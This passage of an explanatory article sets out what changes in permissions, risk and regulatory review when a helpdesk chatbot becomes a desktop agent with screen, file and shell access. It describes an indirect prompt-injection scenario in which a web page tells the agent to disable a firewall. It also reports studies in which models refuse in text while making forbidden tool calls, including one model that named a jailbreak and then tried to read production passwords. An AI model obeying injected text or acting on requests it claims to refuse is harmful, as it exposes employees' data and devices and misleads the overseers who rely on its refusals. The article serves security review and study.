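# From support chatbot to desktop agent: why new device access needs a new permission review

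## What is added when a support chatbot becomes a desktop agent?

A support chatbot answers customers' or employees' questions in text and cannot act on their devices. A desktop agent is an AI system that can observe and act on a user's computer through the screen, the files or a command line. The two may share a name, a chat window and a language model, and in 2025 and 2026 several vendors began to offer desktop agents to people who knew only their chatbots. A company that accepts such an upgrade gives software new powers over its employees' machines. Each power is a permission, meaning a grant that lets a given identity do a given thing to a given resource. A permission review is a documented decision on which permissions a system may hold, for which tasks and under which safeguards. Whether the chatbot's review still covers the agent depends on which permissions the upgrade adds.

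### A helpdesk chatbot and its parts

At a hypothetical company, staff reach internal systems through a VPN (virtual private network, an encrypted connection between a laptop and the company's network). An employee opens her laptop in a hotel, the VPN fails, and she asks the company's helpdesk chatbot what to do.

Five parts produce the chatbot's answer. The model generates text in response to text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its actions. In a chatbot, those actions are little more than fetching an article and posting a reply. The knowledge base holds the IT department's articles about VPNs, printers and passwords. The chat channel is the window where the employee types, for instance in Microsoft Teams or Slack. Her login identifies her to the harness, so that she sees only her own support tickets.

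Version 1 of the chatbot explains what to click. For example, it tells an employee to open the VPN program, compare the server address in its settings with the correct one, and reconnect. Microsoft's *Using the Employee Self-service Agent to support IT requests* describes a similar assistant, which gives an employee instructions for the VPN and later opens a ticket for her when Outlook still fails. Opening a ticket is already an action, but it changes only the helpdesk's records. Nothing changes on the laptop unless the employee changes it. *The Silent Leap*, by Gariuolo and Vosseler of the security company Trend Micro, calls this level of ability "instructional" because the assistant can list the steps but cannot take them. The employee is therefore a safeguard that nobody had to design. She can stop if the instructions name a menu that does not exist or tell her to delete something she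 needs.

### Observe, decide, act

In version 2 the company lets the chatbot repair the connection itself. The model still produces only text, but some of that text now takes the form of tool calls, structured outputs with which a model asks the harness to carry out an action. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for screen control with the model Claude, sets out the cycle that follows. For the broken VPN it would run roughly like this:

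1. The harness sends the model the employee's request and a list of tools. Anthropic's current set for the screen has 17, among them taking a screenshot, clicking, typing, scrolling and zooming in on small text.
2. The model replies with a tool call, typically for a screenshot.
3. The harness takes the screenshot and sends the image back.
4. The model works out from the image where the VPN icon is and asks for a click there, giving the position in pixels. The harness clicks, reports "OK", and on request sends a fresh screenshot.
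5. The cycle repeats through the settings window, the server address and the reconnect button. It ends when the model replies without a tool call ("Your VPN is working again") or when the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds that the developer has set.

The employee doesn't need to type anything between the first message and the last. OpenAI's guide *Computer use* compares the harness to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse".

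The model can act on the laptop only through the harness, so a company can turn a chatbot into an agent by changing the harness alone. Claude can return several actions in a single reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. Because one reply may complete a multistep operation, Anthropic advises developers who want a person to confirm important actions to check before each action. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without looking at the result. A mistake of that kind would produce a wrong sentence in a chatbot, but in a desktop agent it can leave the laptop half reconfigured.

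### Screen, files and shell

Device access is any ability to view the screen or control the mouse and keyboard, read or write files, or run commands on a user's machine. Developers often grant these three kinds of access as separate tools. AWS's *Configure an Amazon Bedrock Agent to complete tasks with computer use tools* lists one tool for screenshots, mouse and keyboard, another for viewing, creating and editing files, and a third for running commands.

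**Screen access** combines the power to see the screen and the power to act on it, which an operating system can grant separately. Panaversity's tutorial *Computer Use* explains that on a Mac, Claude needs the Screen Recording permission to see and the Accessibility permission to click, type and scroll; without both, the feature stays off. A screenshot includes whatever is visible, relevant or not, so if the employee's payslip is open next to the VPN window, the screenshot will include it. Anthropic's help page for ordinary users, *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, therefore tells them to close sensitive files first.

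**File access** means reading and writing. The operating system records which accounts may read or change each file, and a program the employee starts normally runs with her rights. Unless its access is restricted further, an agent that can open the VPN log can open her other documents too. The agent only needs to read files to diagnose the fault, but correcting the configuration file also requires write access, which is a separate and more consequential permission.

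**Shell access** lets the agent run commands. A shell is the program that accepts typed commands, usually PowerShell on Windows and Bash on Linux, and every command runs with the rights of some account. An ordinary account lets the agent do roughly what the employee can do, while an administrator's account lets it change the settings of the whole machine, which some network repairs require. Nexthink's *What autonomous AI agents mean for Enterprise IT* (2026) describes a prototype of such a repair agent, built by the company, which sells tools for managing employees' computers. The agent can read logs, run network commands, write its own diagnostic code and attempt a fix, while a separate program runs approved scripts that need higher privileges. Nexthink calls arbitrary code execution on a managed device "one of the highest-risk operations in IT security", a warning made more persuasive by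 the company's commercial interest in playing the danger down.

The three kinds of access overlap. An agent with only screen access can open a file manager and move files, or open a terminal and run commands, unless something blocks those programs. In a milder case that Anthropic describes, Claude may click a link in a mail program and so open Chrome, even if the user never approved Chrome. A reviewer therefore can't assume that an agent listed as "screen only" on a form has no access to files or commands.

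A second way to sort these powers cuts across the first. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* separates "read tools", such as taking a screenshot or reading an inbox, from "write tools", such as deleting a file, running a command or clicking. According to that document, the damage when something goes wrong depends almost entirely on what Claude can read and what it may do.

Set side by side, the two versions of the helpdesk look like this:

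| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name and chat window | Company helpdesk | The same |
| Model | A language model | Possibly the same one |
| What the model reads | The employee's messages, IT's articles | Also the screen, log files and the output of commands |
| What the harness does | Fetches articles, posts replies, opens tickets | Also clicks, edits files and runs commands on the laptop |
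| Whose rights are in play | The employee's, for looking up her tickets | An account on the laptop, hers or an administrator's |
| Who changes the settings | The employee | The agent |

### Products that have made the move

The change is easiest to see in IT support, because vendors advertise it. Channel Insider's *Atera Rolls Out Autopilot to Automate Tickets & Self-Service* (2025) reports that Atera, an Israeli maker of IT management software, launched an automated support product in spring 2025. In CRN's *Atera CEO On Autopilot Platform*, chief executive Gil Pekelman says the product "doesn't just tell you what the problem is, it fixes it". According to Atera, its current assistant for employees, Robin, answers from the customer's knowledge base, checks the state of a device, runs scripts that an administrator has enabled and installs approved software. When the employee's laptop is offline,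 Robin falls back to answers from the knowledge base and cloud services, or may not respond. The same assistant in the same Slack conversation can therefore be close to version 1 or version 2, depending on whether the laptop is online.

TeamViewer, known for software that lets technicians control computers remotely, has twice announced that its agent Tia was moving from advising to acting. *From insight to action* (2025) described a turn from "passive advisor" to "active problem solver". Ten months later, on September 8, 2026, TeamViewer (2026) said that Tia investigates a device during a support session, writes diagnostic scripts where needed, and applies a fix once the IT expert approves. The repetition suggests that the first announcement somewhat overstated what Tia could do at the time. Unlike the invented helpdesk, Tia works beside a technician.

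The closest match to the VPN example is Spark, which Nexthink (2026) launched in January as an agent that fixes faults, including VPN problems, whereas older virtual agents mostly passed tickets along. A company's existing chatbot can hand a conversation over to Spark midway, so employees keep their "familiar front door". This matters for any review because an employee could use the same chat window as last year and have a new agent working on her laptop. Nexthink also reports that Spark resolved more than 70% of issues on first contact at launch, though this is the vendor's own figure.

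General-purpose assistants can now operate users' computers too. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) announced on March 23 that Claude could point, click and open files on a user's machine when it lacked a more direct connection to the program it needed. The feature began on Macs and reached Windows by April 3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). It is now in beta on both systems for individual paying subscribers, but Anthropic does not yet offer it on team or enterprise plans.

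The separation between chat and agent is disappearing. Cowork, the part of Claude that carries out longer tasks on files, used to be a separate option from chat. Anthropic's *Best practices for getting started with Claude Cowork* notes that the same models run in both. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* describes a design now rolling out in which every conversation starts as a chat, and Claude gains the ability to read, edit and create files when a task calls for it. Users no longer have to choose a mode, though they still choose the folders.

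On July 9, 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that on the desktop can use local files and programs, "clicking, typing, and moving files where they need to go". Users switch between Chat and Work within one app, and conversations from both appear in one list. The two modes can use different models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* lists several that users can select for agent tasks but not for ordinary chat.

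Vendors' pages are good evidence of what is on sale, but not of how well it works. An outside test, TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*, at least confirms that ChatGPT can operate desktop applications. The reviewer, Barry Collins, watched it start a playlist in Spotify and assemble a credible magazine cover in Adobe InDesign in ten minutes, with frequent requests for permission. Collins was the only tester, and he tried only a handful of tasks, none of which was an IT repair.

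### The security terms, applied to the VPN

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. To fix the VPN, the agent might need to read one log, edit one configuration file and restart one program, on one laptop, until the fault is gone. An agent with access to the whole screen and an administrator's shell could make the same repair, but it would break the rule. Nexthink's Spark is a partial example of least privilege because it can take only actions that the IT department has approved, and only on the device of the employee who asked.

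A trust boundary is a point where data or instructions pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. Version 1 has an obvious one, where the employee's messages enter. Version 2 has many more, because every screenshot and log may contain text from someone outside the company.

A desktop agent can be attacked through indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in content the model reads, such as a web page, file or email. Suppose an employee's VPN fails because the hotel's Wi-Fi requires guests to sign in on a web page first. The agent takes a screenshot of the page. Whoever controls that page could add a line saying that support software must switch off the firewall before connecting. The model receives that line and the employee's request as parts of the same input, and it may follow the wrong one. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude in some circumstances follows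 commands found in web pages or images, even against the user's instructions. It has trained Claude to resist such attacks and runs automatic scans for them, but still tells developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data and actions.

Anthropic explains that an injection can succeed only if the model can both read content from outside the sources the user trusts and take actions that could harm the user. Version 1 largely lacks both abilities. Even if the employee pasted the hotel's page into the chat, the likely result would be bad advice. Version 2 has both abilities once it can see the screen and click.

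A threat model describes what could be harmed, by whom or what, through which entry points, and what protections exist. For version 1, this description is short. The chatbot might reveal confidential articles or another person's tickets, or give wrong instructions. The entry points are the chat and the knowledge base, and the protections are the login and the employee's own judgement. For version 2, the risks extend to the laptop's settings, its files and whatever its account can reach on the network. The entry points include anything that appears on the screen or in a log. The employee's judgement protects the laptop only when the harness pauses for her approval, or when she happens to be watching and stops a harmful action in time.

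## When does new access make it a different system that needs a new review?

When the company approved version 1 of its helpdesk, the reviewers judged the risk acceptable because of certain facts about the system. Some of those facts probably never appeared on a form, because they seemed too obvious to write down:

- The model reads only what employees type and what the IT department has written.
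- Its text goes into a chat window or a ticket, where a person reads it.
- The harness uses the employee's login, and only for her own tickets.
- A wrong answer does no harm until a person acts on it.

These are assumptions about inputs, outputs, identities and consequences. An approval depends on them, and it lapses when one of them stops being true, even if the model, the vendor and the chat window stay the same. The new agent may be safe, but the company's reasons for thinking so were about a system that could do much less.

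### What the employee's judgement was worth

The assumption about consequences is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose that one in 200 of the helpdesk's VPN answers contains a step that would damage the laptop's settings, and that employees notice nine out of ten such steps before carrying them out. Over 10,000 conversations, version 1 then leads to

10,000 × 1/200 × 1/10 = 5 damaged laptops.

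Version 2 carries out the steps itself. If the harness never pauses for approval, nobody catches the bad ones in time, and the figure becomes

10,000 × 1/200 × 1 = 50 damaged laptops.

The model makes exactly as many mistakes as before, so the old test result that 99.5% of answers were harmless is still true. But the damage has risen tenfold because the old approval also relied on the employees.

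These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. An employee who asks for help because she doesn't understand VPNs may notice only one bad step in ten. Version 1 would then already damage 45 laptops, and the upgrade would add five. The agent may also make fewer mistakes than the chatbot, since it can check the settings instead of relying on her description. If it made one damaging step in 2,000 conversations, the total would be back to five laptops. So the upgrade could make the helpdesk riskier or safer, or change very little. The company can measure these rates, but it had no reason to measure them for an agent when it approved a chatbot.

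The calculation also gives all damage equal weight. An employee may stop halfway through a bad set of instructions, but an agent with a shell can run all of them, including commands no employee would have typed.

### Affordances

The same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. In 2023, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues proposed terms for describing this difference in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, written for Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies risks from advanced AI. They define a system's affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that are available to it. Internet access and a shell are both affordances.

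Affordances determine which of its abilities a system can use at a given moment. Sharkey and colleagues define a system's absolute capabilities as everything it could do under any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances it can currently obtain. They give the example of a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. Adding these numbers is not among its contextual capabilities, but it is among its reachable ones because the model can find a calculator site.

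The VPN assistant shows why all three kinds of capability matter. If the model can write a correct command for resetting a network connection, resetting the connection is already an absolute capability in version 1, even though the model would only print the command in the chat. It becomes a contextual capability once the harness offers a shell. With screen access alone, it is a reachable capability, because the agent may be able to open a terminal. The tool list on the vendor's data sheet covers only the contextual capabilities.

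A vendor's assurance that "the model has not changed" is relevant only to absolute capabilities, and even those may have changed. Tools usually come with prompts that explain how to use them, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that such prompts can give a system new abilities.

The framework recommends auditing any proposed change in affordances through a risk assessment, an exercise in imagining what could go wrong, and tests. Such changes include removing a guardrail and releasing the system more widely. By that standard, the company would need a new review if it dropped an approval prompt or extended the agent from 50 employees to 5,000, though neither change adds a tool. The framework is a conceptual argument without experiments. It addresses catastrophic risk and openly puts safety ahead of cost, so a helpdesk can use its vocabulary without carrying out every audit it recommends.

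### What existing rules treat as a changed system

Almost any update affects some assumption slightly, so a usable rule needs a threshold. Lawmakers and standards bodies have had to set thresholds for other products, and five sets of rules are relevant here. Two come from NIST, the US national standards agency, and FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies.

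| Rule | What counts as a relevant change | Does it bind an ordinary support chatbot? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(23) | A change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance or the intended purpose | No, it covers only high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
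| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A modification "that may affect the compliance of a product with digital elements", or a new intended purpose | Generally not if it is only a web service; yes if a vendor sells software that runs on the device | December 11, 2027; reporting duties since September 11, 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 35(11) | "a change of the risk represented by processing operations" | Yes, if the company had to assess its impact on data protection | May 25, 2018 |
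| NIST SP 800-37, Revision 2 | A change "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system" | Only in systems run for US federal agencies; voluntary elsewhere | December 2018 |
| FedRAMP | The same definition, with lighter and heavier categories of change | Only as part of a cloud service certified for federal agencies | January 1, 2027, with grace periods; optional since July 4, 2026 |

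The AI Act has the most elaborate test, though it is the least relevant to a helpdesk. Under recital 128, available in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 128*, a high-risk system whose purpose changes "should be considered to be a new AI system" and needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which gives the official definitions, bases a system's intended purpose partly on the provider's promotional and sales materials. A vendor that used to advertise answers and now advertises repairs has therefore changed the system's intended purpose, whatever it calls the release.

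None of this binds the invented company. High-risk systems are certain safety-related products and systems for sensitive areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. A VPN assistant normally belongs to neither group, and giving it shell access doesn't change that. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July and set the dates in the table, excludes software intended solely for user assistance or automation from the definition of a safety component. Most high-risk systems already in use before those dates come under the new rules only after "significant changes in their designs".

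*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft, counts new external tools and greater autonomy among the changes that can affect compliance. The test compares the changed system with the one that was assessed, but a general-purpose chat system has usually had no conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare it with. CERRE also considers a chat system that gains tools and planning and then drifts into a high-risk activity that nobody deployed it for, and thinks the present rule on changed purposes suits that case badly. The Commission's draft guidelines may help, since according to Arthur Cox they extend the high-risk category to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The missing baseline is a problem for an ordinary helpdesk too, but the company can create one by writing down the assumptions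 behind its first approval.

The Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to the VPN assistant because it covers the security of hardware and software on the EU market. It usually doesn't apply to a chatbot that runs entirely on a vendor's servers, but it usually does apply to a program that the vendor sells for installation on laptops, where it takes screenshots or runs commands. Adding device access can therefore bring a helpdesk under a law that did not apply to it before.

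Recitals 41 and 42 of that act distinguish repairs that leave purpose, functions and risk unchanged from upgrades that may require a new conformity assessment. The Commission published guidance on this distinction on July 27, 2026, which is non-binding, but Jones Day (2026) expects supervisory authorities to consult it. According to Lewis Silkin's summary of the part on software, manufacturers should consider whether an update introduces new threat vectors (routes for an attack) or enables new attack scenarios. A screenshot that includes a hotel's web page is a new route, and a shell makes new scenarios possible. Linklaters reports from the March draft that whoever makes or commissions a substantial modification legally becomes the manufacturer. A firm that buys a chatbot, commissions an extension to it and then resells it could therefore become its manufacturer.

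For most European companies, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, matters sooner. It requires an impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk for people, and Article 35(11) requires a review of that assessment when the risk changes. Version 1 handles a few support tickets and may never have needed an assessment. A system that takes screenshots of employees' laptops may well need one, and the company would have to write its first. If an assessment already exists, it would be hard to argue that screenshots of payslips and private messages don't change the risk.

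NIST's definition is the broadest because it depends only on a change's effect on security or privacy and doesn't list products or purposes. FedRAMP adopted it but excludes routine maintenance. It distinguishes adaptive changes, which adjust something that already exists, from transformative changes, which add, replace or remove something. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a provider reports an adaptive change within 10 business days after finishing it. For a transformative change, the provider must announce its initial plans at least 30 business days ahead and its final plans at least 10 business days ahead, then report again afterwards.

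In FedRAMP's AI examples, adding a model to an approved AI service is an adaptive change, as long as customers' data doesn't reach new services. Adding an AI capability that affects federal customers' data in a different way is transformative. FedRAMP therefore gives more weight to what an AI service can do with data than to which model it runs, which is the right priority for a helpdesk too.

### Developers' frameworks and NIST's overlays

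Model developers have accepted a similar principle for their own work. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, including major new features, if they make its earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards inapplicable. The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to update a model's safety report when the model's capabilities or affordances change materially, such as through access to additional tools. Both documents deal with severe risks from the most capable models, and neither imposes obligations on customers. A developer's updated report would also describe the model in general and could not account for one company's laptops, accounts and network.

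NIST has begun to separate chatbots from agents in its guidance on security controls. Its publication SP 800-53 is a catalogue of these controls, and an overlay adapts it to one type of system. NIST (2025) released a concept paper for AI overlays on August 14, 2025. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)*, lists the use of a generative assistant and a single-agent system as separate cases, along with cases for multi-agent systems, predictive AI and developers. The list suggests that NIST expects an agent to need a different set of controls, but it has no rule for a product that moves from one case to the other.

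Progress has been slow. The project's page has only one draft, an annotated outline from January 2026 on predictive AI. The latest update, from October 20, 2026, is a name change, which NIST made because an executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". A company that wants to review a desktop agent this year will have to do so without the overlay.

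### Three objections

Vendors often present device access as a feature update, and in engineering terms it may be one, shipped by the same team in the same app. Much of the evidence about version 1 also still holds. For example, VPN articles that were accurate before the update are still accurate after it. CERRE notes that EU product guidance doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unchanged. The review can therefore be shorter, but it is still needed because a change delivered as a feature may invalidate the old assumptions. FedRAMP classifies ordinary improvements to existing features as adaptive and some new AI capabilities as transformative, though a vendor might announce both in the same way.

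Recital 57 of the Cyber Resilience Act calls on manufacturers to provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible, so that users need not install a new function to get a fix. A company can ask its helpdesk vendor for the same arrangement. It could then keep the chatbot patched and leave the shell switched off until it has finished the review.

The second, stronger objection is that the company has no reason to treat the agent as a new risk if it receives no more access than a technician has. The company's technicians can already see screens, open files and run commands as administrators, and nobody reconsiders their access whenever they learn a new repair.

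Comparing an agent's permissions with a technician's helps estimate how much damage a permission could do. It is less useful for estimating how likely that damage is, because the company based technicians' permissions on assumptions about people who are hired and trained, answer for their mistakes, and each handle perhaps 15 laptops a day. Most technicians would also distrust a hotel sign-in page that told them to switch off the firewall, but an agent might obey it. An agent can work on hundreds of laptops at once, so a misunderstanding that would waste a technician's afternoon could affect many laptops before anyone notices.

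Some differences between the agent and a technician favour the agent. Its harness can record every command, and the company can restrict it to a few scripts, which a skilled technician would find intolerable. Technicians also sometimes fall for fraudulent phone calls. The objection therefore works against the view that software must never have such access, but the company still needs to check whether the safeguards around technicians also work for an agent. If technicians have broader rights than their work requires, copying those rights to the agent would make an existing problem worse.

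FedRAMP provides good evidence for the third objection, that reviewing every change would stop useful work. Cloud providers with government customers long had to ask permission before making significant changes to their services. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes that requirement as one of the largest historical incentives for building separate government versions of cloud services. In February 2026, FedRAMP opened an alternative to providers generally, which lets them notify customers instead of asking their permission. Delay can also harm security by holding up a patch. In an emergency, FedRAMP lets providers make even transformative changes and complete the notices and assessment afterwards. Manufacturers in Europe had a similar worry. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act because it lowers the risk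 that routine security fixes will bring disproportionate burdens.

FedRAMP no longer requires the customer's permission, but it still requires a review. Providers must classify every potentially significant change and record how they did so. Each formal notification must include a security or business impact analysis and the name of the person who approved the change. A preview of the rules that FedRAMP updated on October 13, 2026 links the duty to classify changes to CM-4, the NIST control that requires an organisation to analyse a change's impact before making it.

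The AI Act offers a second way to save effort. The provider of a high-risk system that continues to learn can describe expected changes in its first assessment, and changes within those limits then don't count as substantial. For its helpdesk, a company could similarly approve in advance any new article that passes the IT department's normal editing and any new model that passes a fixed set of tests. The approval has to be specific. CERRE observes that providers can choose how broadly to define their first assessment, and an approval that covers "additional tools" would also cover a shell.

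### Four changes to the VPN assistant

Suppose first that IT adds an article about a new VPN error to version 1. If the article went through the department's usual editing, all four assumptions still hold, and the nearest FedRAMP category is routine change. Sharkey and colleagues are stricter. They want a new audit whenever there is a change to a retrieval database, the store of documents from which a system fetches text for the model, because new documents, such as documentation for offensive hacking software, can give the system new abilities. That concern is sensible for a powerful model with an open-ended job, but a full audit for every new article would be excessive for a helpdesk that adds several a week. An editor who watches for unusual material should be enough there.

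Switching to a new model doesn't change the system's inputs, identities or consequences, provided the model runs in the same place and sends data to nobody new. It may give wrong answers more or less often, so the company should repeat its tests before the switch. FedRAMP would call the change adaptive. In CERRE's example of a high-risk recruitment tool, whether a model swap that significantly affects accuracy is a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it. Version 2 needs more extensive tests because the agent's error rate now directly affects how many laptops are damaged, and the new model may be better or worse at ignoring instructions hidden in a web page.

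With read-only access to the VPN log, the chatbot still can't change anything, so a wrong answer has no effect unless the employee acts on it. But the assumption about inputs no longer holds, because the model now reads text that neither she nor IT wrote. A connection log may include her username, her network address, the times she was online and the name of the Wi-Fi network, which anyone with a router can choose. The assumption about identities also fails, because the harness now needs an account that can read files on her laptop. A short review of these two points would be proportionate, covering which log the chatbot may read, where copies of it go and what happens if a network's name contains an instruction. Under the Cyber Resilience Act's guidance, the log would arguably be a new threat vector. The most likely harms are bad advice and personal data ending up in the wrong place.

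Giving the model a shell invalidates all four assumptions. The model reads whatever its commands return, its output becomes further commands, those commands run with the rights of an account on the laptop, and no one can catch a mistake before it takes effect unless the harness pauses. This change clearly affects the system's security in NIST's sense, and FedRAMP's transformative category fits it best. The company needs a new permission review before any employee gets the feature, even if the vendor has turned it on by default.

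Giving the agent a shell is also a reason to review the help articles again. CERRE describes a hospital where a vendor recalibrates a system that scores patients' risk before surgery. Another system on the ward uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The helpdesk agent depends on help articles in a similar way. In version 1, a wrong command in an article leads to a wrong suggestion, but in version 2 the agent may run that command on every laptop with the fault the article describes. Anyone who can edit an article may therefore, in effect, be able to run commands on employees' computers. The company set its rules for editing articles when a mistake could only make the chatbot's answers worse.

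## Does a model that refuses harmful requests in chat also refuse to act on them?

The company's case for version 1 probably relied in part on a safety evaluation in which someone, usually the model's developer, sent the model many harmful requests and counted the refusals. Version 2 may use the same model, but those results come from a setting in which the model could only write. An employee who asks version 1 how to read a colleague's mail gets either instructions or a refusal. If she asks version 2 to fetch the mail, the reply may contain a refusal, a tool call or both, and the harness carries out the tool call even if the text is a refusal.

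Across six studies from 2026, refusals in chat partly carried over to actions, but the extent varied so much between models that chat results alone are a poor guide to how a model will act.

### The same request with and without tools

The most direct test is *Behavior Beyond Text*, by Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026). They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half benign. Each request comes in three versions. The first is plain chat. The second gives the model tools, for instance to retrieve a patient's record or change a grade. The third keeps the tools and adds pressure, such as a user who claims to be a senior physician with override access. Each model therefore faced 384 harmful requests in all three versions.

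Gupta and colleagues tested five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A program checked every tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or leaving out a required approval number. It flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of the benign runs with tools. Another model, Claude Opus 5, judged which chat answers were refusals.

Their main measure is conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat whose matched tool version produced an unsafe call:

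conditioned divergence = (refused in chat, but unsafe call with tools) ÷ (all refused in chat)

Suppose the company tests its helpdesk model with 100 harmful requests, such as opening a colleague's files or switching off the laptop's security software. In chat, the model refuses 80 of them. When given tools, it makes an unsafe call on 20 of those 80 and on 12 of the 20 it didn't refuse. Conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call with tools, is 20 ÷ 80 = 25%. It excludes the other 12 unsafe calls because the model didn't refuse those requests in chat, but they still matter to the company, which would see 32 unsafe calls in 100 requests.

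In the experiment, conditioned divergence under normal prompting ranged from about 10% to 52%. The last three columns break this down by the wording of the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's messages.

| Model | Refused in chat | Conditioned divergence | Neutral system prompt | Safety wording | Wording that encourages tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
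| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Qwen and Command R refused at fairly similar rates in chat, but Qwen's divergence was five times Command R's. A buyer who compared the two on a chat evaluation would have slightly preferred Qwen.

All five models still made unsafe calls less often on requests they had refused in chat than on those they had not, though the difference was small for Qwen. The published rates imply that Llama made unsafe calls on roughly 23% of the requests it had refused and 48% of those it had not. For Qwen, the figures are about 52% and 62%.

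Command R's low figure reflects how seldom it called tools at all. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. A helpdesk agent that seldom acts will seldom do harm, but it also won't do the job a company buys it for.

Sometimes a model refuses a request in text and acts on it in the same turn. For example, when prompted to "quietly pull" a patient's full record without an access request, Gemma replied that it could not, citing privacy and ethics. In the same turn, it called the record tool with the option for protected health data switched on.

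### What the system prompt can do

Safety wording in the system prompt reduced divergence in all five models. It nearly eliminated divergence in Gemma but made almost no difference in Mistral, and Qwen still made unsafe calls on 39% of the requests it had refused in chat. Encouraging tool use roughly doubled divergence in Mistral and Command R but not in the others. Pressure from the user increased divergence only in Qwen, from 52% to 66%, and in Mistral, from 29% to 35%.

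For the helpdesk, the vendor's instructions therefore also need testing. A system prompt that tells the agent to fix faults promptly without bothering the employee is good product design, but it may also make the agent more likely to do things it should refuse.

### How far to trust these numbers

All five models date from 2025 or earlier and are small by current standards. The harness was only a list of tools, without planning or memory, and the tool calls were never executed. A real desktop agent works through many steps and sees the result of each, which gives it more chances to go wrong but also more chances to stop.

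The chat prompts never mention tools, while the tool prompts tell the model to use a particular one, so some of the divergence may come from the wording rather than the tools. Gupta and colleagues concede this when they discuss the models' internals, but elsewhere they call the failure intrinsic to the tool setting, which their design can't establish. Llama's results also need caution because its rate of unsafe calls is 29% in the main comparison but between 45% and 61% in the later experiments on its internals, and the paper does not explain the difference.

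The problem with the wording matters more to a scientist than to a company, because people do talk differently to an agent. A user who would ask a chatbot "How would I turn off the firewall?" tells an agent "turn off the firewall", and the company needs to know what the agent does then, whatever the cause.

### When the agent's own refusal is unreliable

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, had already tested stronger models in February, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Their six models produced 17,420 usable runs in six regulated fields. Five of the seven harmful requests in each field used a jailbreak, which is phrasing meant to get round a model's refusals, and the other two were plain. The models had tools in every run, although Gupta and colleagues describe the study as posing each request with and without them. The study compares what the model wrote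 at the end of a run with the tools it had called during it. It therefore shows whether an agent that wrote a refusal had acted on the request anyway, but not whether a model that refuses in chat would also refuse when given tools.

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat often still tries to carry it out. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but had also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude did so in 7% of its refusals. When the system prompt used safety wording, the rates fell, ranging from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek. Even then, models both refused and attempted a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of all harmful runs under that wording.

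Some of these cases are milder than they sound. The model writes its answer after making the tool calls, so it may have looked something up, seen that it was sensitive and declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this but still count the lookup as a violation. On a laptop, the value of a late refusal would depend on the tool. It still does some good if the agent has only read a file, but none if the agent has deleted one.

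System prompts also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 attempted no forbidden call in 16% of harmful runs with encouragement, 31% with neutral wording and 73% with safety wording. Claude's results varied least, at 74%, 80% and 95%. Much of its lead came from runs in which it called no tools at all, which made up 74% of its neutral runs. Among the runs with at least one tool call, all six models did about equally badly, and only 11% to 24% of those runs had no forbidden calls.

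The field closest to a helpdesk was IT operations, with tools that read configurations and manage passwords. Under neutral wording, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 98% of the employment cases but only 49% of the IT cases, and none of the other five models exceeded 38% in IT. A good average across many fields can hide a poor result in the one the company cares about.

In one IT run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was a jailbreak and that it would respect security practices. It then decided to proceed and "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission", and tried to read four production passwords and keys. A control blocked the calls in that run. But if a company relies on the model to refuse, and the model assumes something else will block the calls, nothing will stop them.

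The models attempted forbidden calls about as often when those calls were blocked as when they were not, although the experiment could have missed a difference smaller than about 10 percentage points. Blocking did reduce how often personal data reached the final answer in all six models.

### Does training on refusals carry over?

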